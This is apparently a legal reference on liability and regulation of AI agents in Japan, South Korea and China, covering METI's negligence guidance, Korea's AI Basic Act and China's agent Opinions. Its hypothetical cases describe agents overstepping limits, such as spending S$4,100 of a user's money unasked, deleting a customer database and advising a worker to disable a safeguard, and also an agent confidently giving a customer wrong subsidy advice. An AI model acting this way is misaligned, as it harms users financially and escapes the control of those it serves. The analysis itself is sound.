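In the first case, from 1993, someone withdrew a customer's money with the genuine card and the correct PIN. The bank's terms said it was not liable for such withdrawals. The court upheld those terms, except in special circumstances such as the bank managing PINs poorly. Cards at the time stored the PIN on the magnetic stripe, where someone with a commercially available reader could decode it. The court held that this took a fair amount of computer skill and that the system was secure enough for the bank to rely on its terms.

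The second judgment, from 2003, held that to be free of negligence, a bank must set up and manage the whole system with care to prevent unauthorised withdrawals as far as possible. That includes telling depositors clearly that money can be withdrawn by machine.

Both judgments applied Article 478 of the Civil Code, which determines when a payment to the wrong person still counts as valid, and did not concern negligence under Article 709. METI nevertheless draws from them the general principle that where a system acts without a person, a court should examine how the company installed and ran it.

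The principle is sensible, but an agent is not quite like a cash machine. A cash machine that pays a thief with the right card and PIN has worked as intended, while an agent that misreads a request has made the mistake itself. Nobody can list everything an agent might do, the way a bank can list the conditions under which its machine pays out. The test of accuracy and safety therefore has to cover much of what fixed rules cover for a cash machine.

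### From checking outputs to running a sound process

A deployer of substitutive AI must first build a suitable work process around it by choosing a task fit for automation, choosing a system good enough for that task, and adding human review where the AI is weak. The deployer must then run the process with care, for example by checking whether an update has made the AI less accurate. If the deployer does both, METI would not expect it to find and correct every bad output.

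In the fifth case, for example, an inspection company uses X-rays and AI to look for metal in new bags. The AI detects about 98% of foreign objects of 1 mm or larger under specified conditions, and it sends uncertain images to human inspectors. This process is more accurate than human inspection alone and takes about half the time. After three years without a serious miss, the AI fails to detect a two-centimetre cutter blade behind a component of a bag, and the blade injures a customer.

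METI thinks this AI is very likely substitutive. It saves a great deal of time and compares well with the standard in a 2014 Tokyo District Court judgment on the same kind of work. The court held that an inspection contractor had promised only to find most of the foreign objects that a person of average attentiveness would typically detect. The inspection company would probably not be negligent if it had set a sensible threshold for human review, used experienced reviewers and watched for a decline in the AI's performance.

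The customer would still receive compensation, because the bag's manufacturer is liable for defects even if it was not careless. Few people harmed by a software agent have a similar fallback.

The developer of substitutive AI has heavier duties than the developer of assistive AI because no person reviews the output before it can cause harm. The developer should make the system as accurate and safe as is reasonably feasible, plan for some bad outputs, and tell the deployer where human involvement is desirable.

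### The wrong answer about the subsidy

METI applies these ideas to an agent in its seventh case. Company Q sells online courses and has automated most of its customer support with an agent from P, which is both developer and provider. The agent can consult Q's internal manuals and product information and search the internet. A customer, V, asks whether a course qualifies for a public subsidy. According to Q's own records, it does not. The agent finds web pages suggesting that the subsidy applies widely, tells V that the course is eligible and encourages her to consider buying it. She enrols and then learns that she cannot get the subsidy.

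A company that misdescribes its product to a customer may breach a duty to explain and be liable under Article 709. METI cites a 2003 Otsu District Court judgment that recognised such a duty in a similar case. It is harder to decide whether Q was careless, because no employee wrote the answer.

Q has a good argument that the agent was necessary, because it cut waiting times and gives specific answers late at night and on holidays, which would be hard with staff alone. Accuracy is harder for Q to defend. Consumer protection requires a high standard when a company gives information that affects an important decision, and eligibility for a subsidy may well decide whether someone buys a course. A court would ask whether Q's system was designed to answer that question accurately and, if so, what unusual chain of events led to the error. If the agent could not answer reliably, the court would ask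 why Q did not pass such questions to an employee.

| Party | If the agent is substitutive | If the agent is assistive |
|---|---|---|
| Q, the deployer | Must build and run a sound process. If it did, a court is less likely to find it negligent for a wrong answer. | Must check important answers. It may be liable if an employee relied on a wrong answer, or if it had too few staff to check. |
| P, the developer and provider | Must design the agent to handle outside information and tools properly, and consider and explain where people should be involved. | Must explain the agent's functions, proper use and important risks. It may need design safeguards if the agent behaves in unexpected ways that Q cannot manage. |

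The category matters most when Q has a good system that makes a rare mistake. If the agent is substitutive, Q may owe V nothing under Article 709, because Q did what a careful company would do. If the agent is assistive, Q is probably liable for the same loss from the same answer, because an employee should have checked it.

A company with a poor system gains little from arguing about how the system should be categorized. If the agent was too inaccurate to replace an employee, it fails the test for substitutive AI, and Q should not have let it answer on its own.

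The facts suggest that Q's process was weak. Q's own records contained the correct answer, and an obvious precaution would have been to make the agent prioritize those records over the open internet for questions about Q's courses. METI does not decide whether the process was weak, which would depend on what Q knew and what P had told it.

Q might also have warned customers that an AI was answering and could be wrong. METI says a clear advance warning may be important evidence of reasonable precautions. But the warning should not count for much if Q's agent then firmly stated that the course was eligible and recommended it, because customers have few better places to check a course's eligibility than with its seller.

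If Japanese law applied to Mei's case, a court might use the same reasoning. The booking company could show necessity because it had a queue of stranded passengers the evening before their flights. But its process was probably unsound, regardless of the agent's general record. A reasonable travel clerk would have asked Mei before spending S$4,100 of her money, and the company had removed the limit that would have made the agent stop.

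### How following the guidelines helps a company

In METI's view, a company that followed the AI Guidelines for Business can use this to support an argument that it could not have foreseen the harm or took due care to avoid it, but following them does not settle whether the company was negligent.

Suppose Q had listed the topics on which customers rely most, including subsidies, tested the agent's answers, sent doubtful ones to staff, recorded errors and corrected their causes. If the agent then gave V a wrong answer because of a rare fault that no test had revealed, Q would have a strong defence. A company that installed the same agent without taking any of these steps would have much less evidence to offer a court.

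Checking suppliers can also help a deployer. It might confirm that its supplier is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, then obtain the supplier's assessment of the product's limits and compare those limits with its own needs. METI would count these steps together as evidence of reasonable precautions. The certificate alone would be weak evidence that an agent can answer questions on subsidies.

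A risk analysis can also be used as evidence against the company that wrote it. The law firm Kitahama Partners warns that a company may be liable if it recognised a serious risk and still did not require human judgment. If Q had written in a memo that the agent often gets subsidies wrong, the memo would help V prove that Q foresaw the harm. But the firm also lists neglect of proper risk analysis as a possible ground for liability, so a company that skips the analysis may be liable too.

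The guidelines are less helpful to companies for agents than for older forms of AI. METI's study group noted that methods for governing agents were still developing worldwide and expected later guidance to provide the details. Until then, a company that follows the guidelines may still be unsure whether a court will consider its precautions sufficient.

### AI inside a machine

Unlike the EU's revised product liability directive, Japan's Product Liability Act covers software only as part of a physical product. In its sixth case, METI considers several ways a robot that moves goods around a warehouse might cause an accident.

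In one version, a worker carries a stepladder sideways on his shoulder. The robot's camera does not recognise the unusual shape as a person, so the robot does not slow down early. Its emergency stop works, but the worker has stepped too close, and the robot hits him. METI thinks a court is unlikely to find a design defect just for the AI's failure to recognise the worker, because developers cannot easily train AI for every exceptional situation and the manufacturer had installed the emergency stop as a second safeguard. The warehouse operator may be liable instead if it should have suspended the robots while staff dealt with an unusual problem.

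The study group disagreed about whether a fault introduced by a software update counts as a defect. The law covers only defects present when the manufacturer delivered the product, but an update may come months later. One view is that such a fault counts only if the robot already had a problem at delivery that made an update necessary. The other is that a manufacturer that sells a product with updates in mind in effect delivers part of it again with each update, so the fault counts. The second view suits agents better, since their behaviour may change substantially after a sale, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of delivery.

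In another version, the robot's AI diagnoses faults and recommends that a worker disable a safeguard. METI thinks product liability can apply even if the AI runs on a distant server, as long as the AI and the robot work as one system and the robot displays the advice. If the manufacturer offered the AI as a substitute for a technician, a court could compare its advice with that of an ordinary technician. If it offered the AI only as an aid, clear warnings might be enough. In either case, a robot that lets untrained staff switch off its safeguards may have a design defect.

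This reasoning could bring some remote agents under strict liability through the machines they operate. V and Mei could not rely on it because they dealt only with software. The Act also requires damage to life, body or property, and an unwanted fee or fare may not qualify.

### Getting the evidence

V has to prove negligence, but only Q and P know how they tested the agent, which sources it consulted and whether other customers had complained. When companies decide what to log and for how long, MIC and METI advise them to consider that the records may help to find the cause of an accident or prove liability. However, a company that expects to lose a lawsuit has a reason to keep fewer records.

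V can ask the court to order a company to produce documents. The company may refuse if they contain technical or professional secrets that deserve protection, and the court then weighs the harm of disclosure against V's need for the evidence. If the company is a party to the lawsuit and disobeys the order, the court may accept V's account of what the documents say. If V also has no other realistic way to prove what she wanted to show with the documents, the court may accept that as true. A company that is not a party faces only a fine for disobeying, so V has a reason to sue P as well as Q.

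Courts have sometimes made the burden lighter by presuming negligence. METI describes three kinds of precedent:

- In 1996, the Supreme Court held that a doctor who ignores the precautions on a medicine's package insert is presumed negligent if an accident follows, unless the doctor had a good reason.
- In 1957 and 1964, in cases about infected injections, the same court found negligence without deciding which of several possible lapses had caused the infection.
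- In 1994, a district court in Gifu held that the defendant had to show first that a river barrage was safe, because it held the relevant material.

METI says that courts cannot simply transfer these approaches to AI and should reserve them for exceptional circumstances, such as serious threats to life or health. The first approach still offers a promising argument against a deployer that ignored its provider's instructions. If P had told Q to have staff check questions about subsidies and Q had not done so, V could compare Q to the doctor. She might not persuade a court, though, because only a course fee is at stake.

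The study group warned that a company may prefer to pay a settlement rather than reveal how its AI failed, which leaves other companies unable to learn from the failure. The group suggested that regulators might need their own ways to collect this information.

### Would a better system have prevented the harm?

Even if V proves that a company was careless, she must still show that the carelessness caused her loss. This is difficult when the company's fault was using an AI that makes too many mistakes, because even a good AI makes some.

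METI illustrates the problem with an example about inspecting goods. A company uses a system that detects 70% of foreign objects when it should have used one that detects 90%. The system misses an object that a reasonable person would have noticed, and someone is injured. The two percentages alone don't show whether the better system would have caught that object.

The following estimate is this reference's own and does not appear in METI's guidance. Of 100 foreign objects, the better system misses 10 and the worse one misses 30. If the better system catches everything the worse one does, it would have caught 20 of the 30 objects the worse one missed, or two-thirds.

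Two-thirds is also the lowest possible share, as long as both rates apply to the same 100 objects. The better system misses only 10 objects, so it must catch at least 20 of those 30. If the two systems' errors were unrelated, it would catch 27.

The result depends on the ratio between the error rate the law allowed and the company's actual error rate. If the law required 99% accuracy and the company delivered 95%, a system that met the standard would have prevented at least four-fifths of the errors. If the law required 90% and the company delivered 85%, such a system would have prevented at least one-third, even though the gap is five points rather than four.

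Since a 1975 Supreme Court judgment, Japanese courts have required proof of causation to "a high degree of probability" in light of experience, but not to scientific certainty. METI attaches no percentage to that phrase. A two-thirds chance of causation would meet a more-likely-than-not standard, but on its own it would probably fall short of the Japanese one.

The injured person can add other evidence. In 1969 the Supreme Court accepted that X-rays had caused a patient's skin cancer, partly because of statistics and partly because the cancer appeared only where doctors had applied the rays. In the inspection example, a reasonable person would have noticed the object, which suggests that it was easy to detect and that the better system would more likely have found it. If the company kept the X-ray image, an expert could run it through a better system. The same test would be less conclusive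 for an agent like Q's, which may search different web pages on a second attempt and give a different answer.

Courts have occasionally awarded partial damages when they could not establish a cause with enough confidence. In lawsuits over Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning, some judges multiplied the plaintiffs' damages by the probability that they had the disease. The Osaka District Court used probabilities from 15% to 40%. Under this approach, a person who had a two-thirds chance of avoiding a ¥3 million loss would receive ¥2 million. METI considers these precedents narrow because they arose from pollution and the limits of medical knowledge, but the study group did not rule out a similar approach where statistics are the only evidence of what an AI's error caused.

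This kind of estimate also requires the agent's actual error rate and the required error rate, and V would struggle to obtain either. Q holds the records needed to calculate the actual rate. The required rate does not yet exist, and METI acknowledges that there are no clear standards for how accurate substitutive AI must be.

### What METI left out

The guidance interprets existing law and creates no new rules. METI warns that courts may reject its views and that changes in technology could make them outdated. It hopes the guidance will be useful while courts build up precedents, which generally takes a long time. For now, Kitahama Partners advise companies to treat uncertainty about liability as a risk of using AI.

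Contract claims are largely outside its scope, including a deployer's claim against its supplier when an agent deletes the deployer's own customer database.

The study group kept its examples simple and did not consider open-source AI, which a deployer may download without any contract or contact with the developer. It is unclear how such a developer would fulfil a duty to explain the risks to people it has never dealt with.

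The group also did not consider cases in which the developer, the provider and the deployer are three separate companies, as in Mei's case. METI says only that the duties of developers and providers may vary with their roles in the supply chain. Companies can divide the risk among themselves by contract, and MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2”* (2026) recommends considering this when supply chains are complex. Even with such a contract, Mei would still have to find out which of the three companies had been careless.

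## What does South Korea's AI law require of those who run agents?

Unlike Singapore and Japan, South Korea has a binding AI law with fines. But a company that runs an agent in its own operations usually has no duties under it. The science ministry treats such a company as a customer whom the law protects, and places the duties on whoever supplied the AI.

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024 with one vote against. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, along with an enforcement decree that supplies many of the details. The Ministry of Science and ICT also issued notices and guidelines. *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the guidelines as non-binding. They still matter a great deal for agents because they interpret who has to comply.

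### Who is an operator and who is only a user

The Act places duties on "AI business operators", which develop AI and provide it to others, or use that AI to provide their own products or services. The second description seems to fit deployers. However, *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) explains that the ministry chose a narrower reading because it worried about burdening every industry at once. Park teaches law at Seoul National University and sat on the presidential AI council that later called for changes to the Act, so he is a party to this dispute as well as an observer.

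In his example, one firm builds a hiring tool, a second resells it, and a third uses it to assess a job applicant. Under the ministry's guideline, the first two are operators and must protect the hiring company, which is a "user", someone who receives an AI product or service. The applicant, who may be turned down because of the software, is neither an operator nor a user. The EU's AI Act would give the hiring company duties towards the applicant.

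A company counts as an operator if it offers a service in which customers use AI themselves, but not if it only uses AI internally or sells what the AI produced. Park doubts that courts would accept this reading, since a business that provides services "by use of" someone else's AI sounds much more like a deployer than a reseller.

### High-impact AI

An AI system is high-impact if it operates in one of ten listed fields and is likely to significantly affect or endanger life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The fields include energy, medical devices, transport, and judgments such as hiring and loan review. Operators must check in advance whether their AI qualifies, and they can ask the ministry to confirm it. For AI that does qualify, Article 34 requires:

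- a risk management plan
- a plan for explaining results, the main criteria behind them and the training data, as far as is technically feasible
- a plan for protecting users
- human management and oversight
- documents that prove what the operator did

Under the ministry's guideline, developers and sellers should support human oversight by setting standards for when a person should step in, providing the means to do so, inspecting the system regularly and training people. A developer can build an emergency stop into a loan agent, but the developer cannot know whether the bank's staff have time to use it. Park also points out that developers are supposed to inform and train the businesses that pass on their AI, which is hardly possible for a model that anyone can download.

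Operators should also "endeavour" to assess how high-impact AI affects people's fundamental rights. This is the only high-impact duty in the Act that protects everyone affected, and there is no penalty for skipping it.

The ministry has acknowledged that little except highly automated driving currently meets the definition, and says it aimed these rules at future risks. The guideline excludes most uses in which a person makes the final decision about someone's rights.

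### Transparency, very large models and fines

The transparency duties are much broader because they also cover generative AI, including the language models inside most agents. Operators must tell users in advance that a product runs on such AI, and must label its output. A notice in the terms of service is enough, according to Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act*, which describes the draft decree. The draft exempted internal business use and cases where the use of AI is obvious. The rules are strictest for realistic fake images, audio and video, which must carry a label that people can recognise.

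Safety duties apply to AI systems that were trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, use state-of-the-art technology, and pose a risk of broad, significant harm. The operator of such a system must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to accidents, and report the results to the ministry. When Park wrote, no Korean model had reached the computing threshold, and probably only a few American ones had.

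Training compute is a poor measure of how dangerous an agent is. Park notes that the computation a model uses while running now matters about as much as the computation used to train it. And a model below the threshold can still do serious damage if a company connects it to a payment system.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about US$21,000. According to Cooley, an international law firm, the ministry can impose it for failing to notify users, failing to appoint a local representative when a foreign company needs one, disobeying an order, or refusing an inspection. Poor human oversight is not on that list, so the ministry would first have to order the operator to improve it, and could fine the operator only for disobeying.

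The ministry announced a one-year grace period from January 2026, during which it will not impose fines and will investigate only serious cases, such as deaths or human rights abuses.

### Three agents under the Act

Suppose a bank buys an agent that screens loan applicants. Loan review is a listed field, and the guideline covers certain types of review that AI significantly affects. If the agent qualifies as high-impact, its developer and seller have all the high-impact duties. They owe protection to the bank, which probably has no duties itself because it only uses the agent to make its lending decisions. A bank that builds such an agent only for its own use may also have no duties, and in that case no supplier has them either.

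Mei uses her travel agent herself, through the booking company's app, so the company is probably an operator and Mei a user, although the company could argue that it sells tickets, not AI. Booking travel is not a listed field, so the company would only have to tell her that the service runs on generative AI and label the output. If it did both, the ministry would have little reason under the Act to object, even if the app spent S$4,100 of her money without asking.

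The third agent writes and runs code for a company's own engineers. Its supplier has to notify the company and label the output, which for code can mean adding a comment to the file. The company is a user under the Act, so it would not breach the Act if the agent deleted a customer database.

| Agent | Duties of the supplier | Duties of the deployer | Who the Act protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan screening | Notice and, if the agent is high-impact, the five Article 34 measures | Probably none | The bank |
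| Travel booking | Notice and labelling | Probably notice and labelling | The customer |
| Coding | Notice and labelling | None | The company that uses it |

In all three cases, the developer of the underlying model also has the safety duties if the model meets the criteria for very large systems.

A deployer has duties if its customers operate the agent, but usually has none if the agent works in the back office, even if it decides who gets a loan. The duties therefore don't depend on how much harm an agent can do. From 28 February 2027, a separate law on AI in public administration will partly change this for public bodies by requiring them to assess the impact of AI they deploy.

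### The right to refuse an automated decision

The rejected loan applicant has to rely on privacy law. Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, in force since March 2024, applies to whoever processes the applicant's data, so it binds the bank directly. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (Yang, 2025) describes it as giving people a right of consent and a right to know where AI is involved.

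The article covers decisions by fully automated systems, including AI. If such a decision significantly affects a person's rights or duties, the person can refuse it. The organisation must then stop applying the decision or have a human redo it, unless it has a good reason not to. People can also ask for an explanation of an automated decision.

The right to refuse does not apply if the organisation relied on the person's consent, a legal requirement, or the need to make or perform a contract with them. A bank can often rely on one of these, which leaves the applicant with only a right to an explanation. The Credit Information Act adds a right to have automated credit assessments explained, and to ask for a new assessment after correcting the data.

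The words "fully automated" create another gap, because a bank can argue that a person made the decision if a loan officer approves each of the agent's recommendations. The officer's approval may also help keep the agent out of the high-impact category. Both laws therefore give companies a reason to add a person to the process, but merely clicking "approve" should not be enough for either result.

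If a purchase counts as a decision about Mei, she might use Article 37-2 to ask why the agent chose that seat, but doing so would not get her money back.

### Compensation

The AI Basic Act has no article on compensation (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). Under the guidelines, suppliers should try to compensate users, but Park considers this excessive when the user is a business that can already claim under its contract.

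Everyone else depends on general law. Article 750 of the Civil Act imposes fault liability, as in Japan, so a claimant has the same trouble finding a careless human decision behind an agent's action. Under Article 756, an employer can also be liable for its employees' carelessness at work. These rules apply even to deployers that the AI Basic Act does not cover. A bank that never tested its loan agent could be at fault even though the Act did not require testing. A rejected applicant would still need to prove that a sound process would have approved the loan.

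South Korea's Product Liability Act, like Japan's, probably covers an agent only when it is part of a machine. Since 2018, courts have presumed that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm if the claimant proves that she was using the product normally, that the cause of the harm lay within the manufacturer's control, and that such harm does not ordinarily happen without a defect. A manufacturer that knew of a defect and did nothing may owe up to three times the loss if someone suffers serious physical harm. Neither Mei nor the loan applicant could use these rules.

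### What officials have issued on agents

By early December 2026, the agencies had mostly produced plans for guidance on agents. The Personal Information Protection Commission published general guidelines on generative AI in August 2025. Digital Today reported that the commission turned to agents in early 2026 and set up a council of 37 experts, and that standards for agents' use of personal data were due in June. In March the commission warned that an agent's authority could grow unintentionally as the agent connects one service to another, according to MLex's *South Korean regulator explores privacy risks from emerging agentic AI systems* (2026).

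The standards did not appear in June. Over the summer Kim Byoung-pil, a professor at the university KAIST, surveyed 15 organisations that develop or use agents, and presented the results to the council on 23 September. The organisations generally required a person to approve payments, changes to personal data or permissions, and transfers of data to outsiders. Some also used a system separate from the model to decide whether an agent could access personal data. Singapore recommends these kinds of control, and the organisations had adopted them without any rule specific to agents.

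The survey reported in *AI가 '알아서' 일하는 에이전틱 AI 시대* (최, 2026) also asked where the law was unclear. Eight of the 15 organisations named the status and responsibility of the various parties, more than any other issue. Seven were unsure how much of a user's authority they could hand to an agent, and six did not know how long to keep its conversation records and memory. The sample is small, and organisations that agree to discuss their safeguards may have better ones than most. They probably also have better legal advice, so other organisations may be at least as unsure about the law.

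The commission now plans to publish its guide in December. On 7 December its chair, Song Kyung-hee, said that an agent should access only the minimum data it needs for its task, and that accessing more may exceed what the person consented to, according to iNews24's *송경희 개보위원장 "AI 에이전트, 최소한의 개인정보에만 접근해야"* (2026). The guide will mainly explain how existing privacy law applies, but Song also said some aspects of agents may need new rules.

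KISA, the state internet security agency, is extending its AI security guide to agents and plans a checklist for companies that deploy them, according to *Südkorea macht Regeln für autonome KI-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026). The science ministry is considering agents as it works on amending the Act.

### Too broad or too weak?

Industry groups think the Act covers too much. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, proposes limiting the definition of an AI system to machine learning whose parameters the provider or user does not know. That would exempt simpler software, but all three agents above would remain covered if they run on language models. The paper's objection to procedure is more relevant to them. Its Korean edition argues that labels, computing thresholds and high-impact designations create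 paperwork without making companies meaningfully accountable, and Mei's case supports this.

Civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent" when the ministry published its draft decree in November 2025, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025). Their objections included the narrow scope of the safety duties. *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly argues that the law is largely symbolic because its penalties are delayed and its reach is narrow.

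Both complaints can be true, because the Act requires notices and labels on many products, but its stricter duties apply to very few and often protect the wrong party.

The ministry told industry that the Act is a tool for managing risk, not overregulation. It offered the grace period but denied reports that it had decided to delay the rules by three years. It told those who wanted more protection that it would listen during the consultation. The presidential council conceded much of the criticism. In its action plan, the council describes the regulatory provisions as lacking clarity and enforceability, and tells the ministry to protect "affected persons" instead of users and to divide duties properly among developers, distributors and deployers. The first change would extend the Act's protection to the loan applicant. The second is less certain to give the bank duties, because Park and others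 want to leave much of the deployment stage to laws for each sector.

### Attempts to amend the Act

The one amendment that took effect in 2026 did not address this. It mainly promotes the use of AI in the public sector and support for people who have difficulty using AI. Part of it applied from 22 January and the rest was due to follow on 21 July, according to a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

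Members of parliament have proposed more relevant changes. They introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*). One, from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and 11 colleagues, would require operators to define an agent's authority in advance and manage the security risks and malfunctions that come from connecting it to outside systems. This would turn a central recommendation of Singapore's framework into law. If "operator" keeps its current meaning, though, the bill would bind Mei's booking company but not the bank. Another bill would add AI that assigns or manages workers to the high-impact list.

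In September, 12 lawmakers introduced a separate bill that would let people demand an explanation or review of AI decisions in public services, according to ZDNet Korea's *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의* (2026).

The science ministry is preparing its own amendments. It convened about 50 experts in March, and a smaller group began drafting in September, with agents on its agenda. ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (2026) reported that the ministry planned to pursue the reform in the last quarter of the year. Where the experts disagree sharply, the drafters may write two versions of an article of the law.

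On 6 November, the presidential council adopted principles for all AI legislation, after lawmakers had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months. Under the principles, as reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (김, 2026), ministries should amend existing laws before writing new ones, and clarify companies' current duties before adding any. They should legislate quickly only if misuse of AI creates a real danger to life, safety or basic rights that existing law cannot handle. Kim Hyun's bill follows the first principle but does not clearly follow the second, since it would add a duty. A harm such as an unwanted plane ticket would be unlikely to meet the test for urgent legislation.

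## What does China require of agents and their providers?

China has no general AI law. Three agencies issued a policy document on agents in May 2026, but it carries no penalties. The rules that do carry penalties cover AI services, personal data and cybersecurity, and regulators wrote most of them with chatbots and recommendation feeds in mind. These rules apply to agents in many ways but rarely address agents spending someone's money.

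### What counts as an agent

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the economic planning agency (NDRC) and the industry ministry (MIIT) issued the Implementation Opinions on intelligent agents on 8 May. *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, a post in the newsletter Geopolitechs, includes a full translation. Ten of the 38 items concern safety and governance, and the rest concern technology, uses and industry.

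Chinese publications had previously used several words for agents, including *zhineng daili* ("intelligent agent") and *zhinengti* ("intelligent entity"), according to DigiChina's *Lexicon*, a guide from Stanford University. The three agencies chose *zhinengti* and defined it by five capabilities, including memory. A Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) official gave phone assistants and cloud-based agents as examples in the agency's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). The Opinions also cover "embodied agents", such as robots that clean hotels or care for elderly people.

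Read literally, the definition requires all five capabilities, so a simple agent that keeps no memory between tasks might not meet it. If a regulator used the same definition to decide which agents must be registered, such an agent might be exempt.

### Who may decide what

Item 6 of the Opinions, on decision-making authority, matters most for accountability. The agencies want clear boundaries between three kinds of decision:

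- decisions that only the user may make
- decisions that the agent may make if the user authorises it
- decisions that the agent may make alone

An agent must not go beyond what its user authorised. Even when it acts on its own, the user keeps the right to know what it does and to have the final say.

The agencies give no examples and do not say who should draw the boundaries. Geopolitechs lists product features that companies will have to sort, such as placing orders, making payments, deleting files and approving loans. Singapore's IMDA is more helpful because it names payments and other irreversible actions as candidates for a checkpoint.

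It is also unclear when the user must have the final say. Before a purchase, it works like a checkpoint, but afterwards it is only a right to object, which is useless for a non-refundable ticket. Mei's booking company could argue that she authorised the purchase when she ticked the box. Mei could reply that nobody can make a final decision about a price they have not seen. Her reading is closer to the wording, but if users had to approve every action in advance, an agent could decide nothing alone. A workable rule would probably have to depend on whether the user can still undo the action.

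The agencies want developers to build rules and guardrails into agents, and to explore blockchain and similar technologies for keeping verifiable records of what agents do in important settings. They also call for tools that can detect, block and reverse an agent's improper behaviour.

Some of the requirements protect the state's interests as much as the user's. Agents should comply with the law and "mainstream societal values". They should not spread harmful values, exploit users through data or human-like behaviour, or make children and elderly people dependent on them.

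### Stricter treatment for sensitive sectors

The agencies plan to regulate agents according to where companies use them and how much harm they could do. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the CAC and the sector's own regulator will decide which uses to permit. They can apply three measures:

- filing, which means registering the agent with the authorities
- testing
- recall of faulty products

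For everyday entertainment and office work, the agencies rely on companies to assess themselves and report information, and on platforms and industry bodies to enforce their own rules. Industry bodies are also supposed to run voluntary credit ratings, which would penalise companies for misconduct such as false advertising or hiding defects.

The Opinions do not list the sensitive sectors, but the agencies' support for mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security suggests that these may be among them. Geopolitechs expects finance, government services and the courts to face strict treatment too. If so, a loan-screening agent like the one in the South Korean example would probably need official clearance in China. Mei's travel agent is harder to classify. Booking flights is neither entertainment nor office work, but it seems unlikely to count as a sensitive sector.

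It is also unclear what recalling an agent would involve. A provider can withdraw a cloud-based agent by switching it off, but it cannot easily withdraw an open-source agent that people have copied to their own computers.

### Did the Opinions become enforceable on 15 July?

Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, calls the Opinions a policy document and notes that China has no dedicated rules for agents yet. The translated text contains no effective date and no penalties. Under many of its items, officials are to "explore", "support" or "encourage" something, and the power to require filing or order a recall depends on other laws and regulations. Some commentary wrongly says the Opinions became enforceable on 15 July 2026.

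The July date belongs to the Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which the CAC and four other government bodies published on 10 April. Jiang (2026), in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, the law firm Latham & Watkins, and Digital Policy Alert all say these rules took effect on 15 July. Digital Policy Alert's entry on the Opinions records only that the CAC issued them on 8 May. The two may have been confused because lawyers often discuss them together. For example, Zhao's *China's new AI rules* groups both with new ethics rules as developments of July 2026.

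The Interim Measures apply to services that simulate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. Providers must disclose that the service is AI, protect minors and step in when a user is in extreme distress. According to Legal 500, they must also submit a safety assessment once a service reaches a certain size, such as a million registered users.

These rules don't cover ordinary customer-service agents, so they wouldn't cover Mei's booking agent. But they could cover an AI companion that also shops for its user. The Interim Measures forbid providers from emotionally manipulating users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, which could include an expensive purchase.

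The Opinions are not law, but some organisations will find them hard to ignore. According to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, thinks they are aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and the largest platforms. He thinks they give these organisations rules for testing and deploying agents. The government both owns and regulates a state-owned bank, so the bank has reason to follow the Opinions even though they carry no fine. A small private company has less reason to follow them, but can use them to predict later rules.

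### Binding rules that already apply

Several binding rules apply to an agent because of what it generates, recommends or decides. Legal 500 describes the main ones:

| Rules | In force | When they apply to an agent | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation provisions | 2022 | It personalises what users see | Transparency and a way to opt out; filing and a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
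| Deep synthesis provisions | 2023 | It generates or alters text, images, audio or video | Checks on users' real names, content management and identification of synthetic content |
| Generative AI measures | 2023 | A provider offers it to the public in China | Lawful training data, content controls, complaint handling and, for some services, filing before launch |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | It produces AI-generated content | Visible labels and hidden identifiers in the file's metadata |
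| Ethics review measures | March 2026 | An organisation researches or develops it | An internal ethics committee and, for high-risk projects, review by outside experts |

The ethics measures come closest to regulating autonomy, because they require outside experts to review highly autonomous decision-making systems that could endanger people's safety or health. An agent that adjusts a patient's treatment might need this review, but one that buys plane tickets would not. The review covers research and development, so regulators may learn little from it about how a hospital later supervises the agent.

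Whether the generative AI measures apply depends heavily on who uses the agent. They exclude research and development that the public cannot access. The law firm Reed Smith warns that a company goes beyond internal use if it packages an agent as a product for customers or suppliers. Chinese regulators would probably treat this as offering the agent to the public, and the company would need to make both an algorithm filing and a generative AI filing. In practice, only companies with a presence in China can file.

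Under these rules, the booking company in Mei's case would probably have to file its agent if it offered the app in mainland China, but a company whose engineers use a coding agent internally probably would not. South Korea makes a similar distinction between customers' use and internal use, but its AI Basic Act has no general requirement to register a service before launch.

Breaches can lead to fines of up to 100,000 yuan, about US$14,700. Authorities can also revoke a company's business licence or order it to shut down the service, and for a large company these penalties matter far more than the fine.

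The CAC is also enforcing the rules more actively. In April 2026 it launched a nationwide campaign against unlawful AI applications, including services that had skipped filing or failed to label their output. In June it opened a platform where the public can report violations.

The authorities learn from filings who offers a service, but an agent that has been through filing can still make an unwanted purchase. None of the duties in the table requires a spending limit or a person's approval before a payment. Legal 500 considers this patchwork of rules poorly suited to the risks of agents, such as users losing control and unclear liability.

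### Data and security law

The Personal Information Protection Law also covers companies that use an agent only in their own operations. Reed Smith advises companies to notify people whose data an agent processes, obtain their explicit consent, assess the effects on their privacy, and sign a data processing agreement with any outside supplier of the model. Rules on data exports also apply if the model runs on a server abroad.

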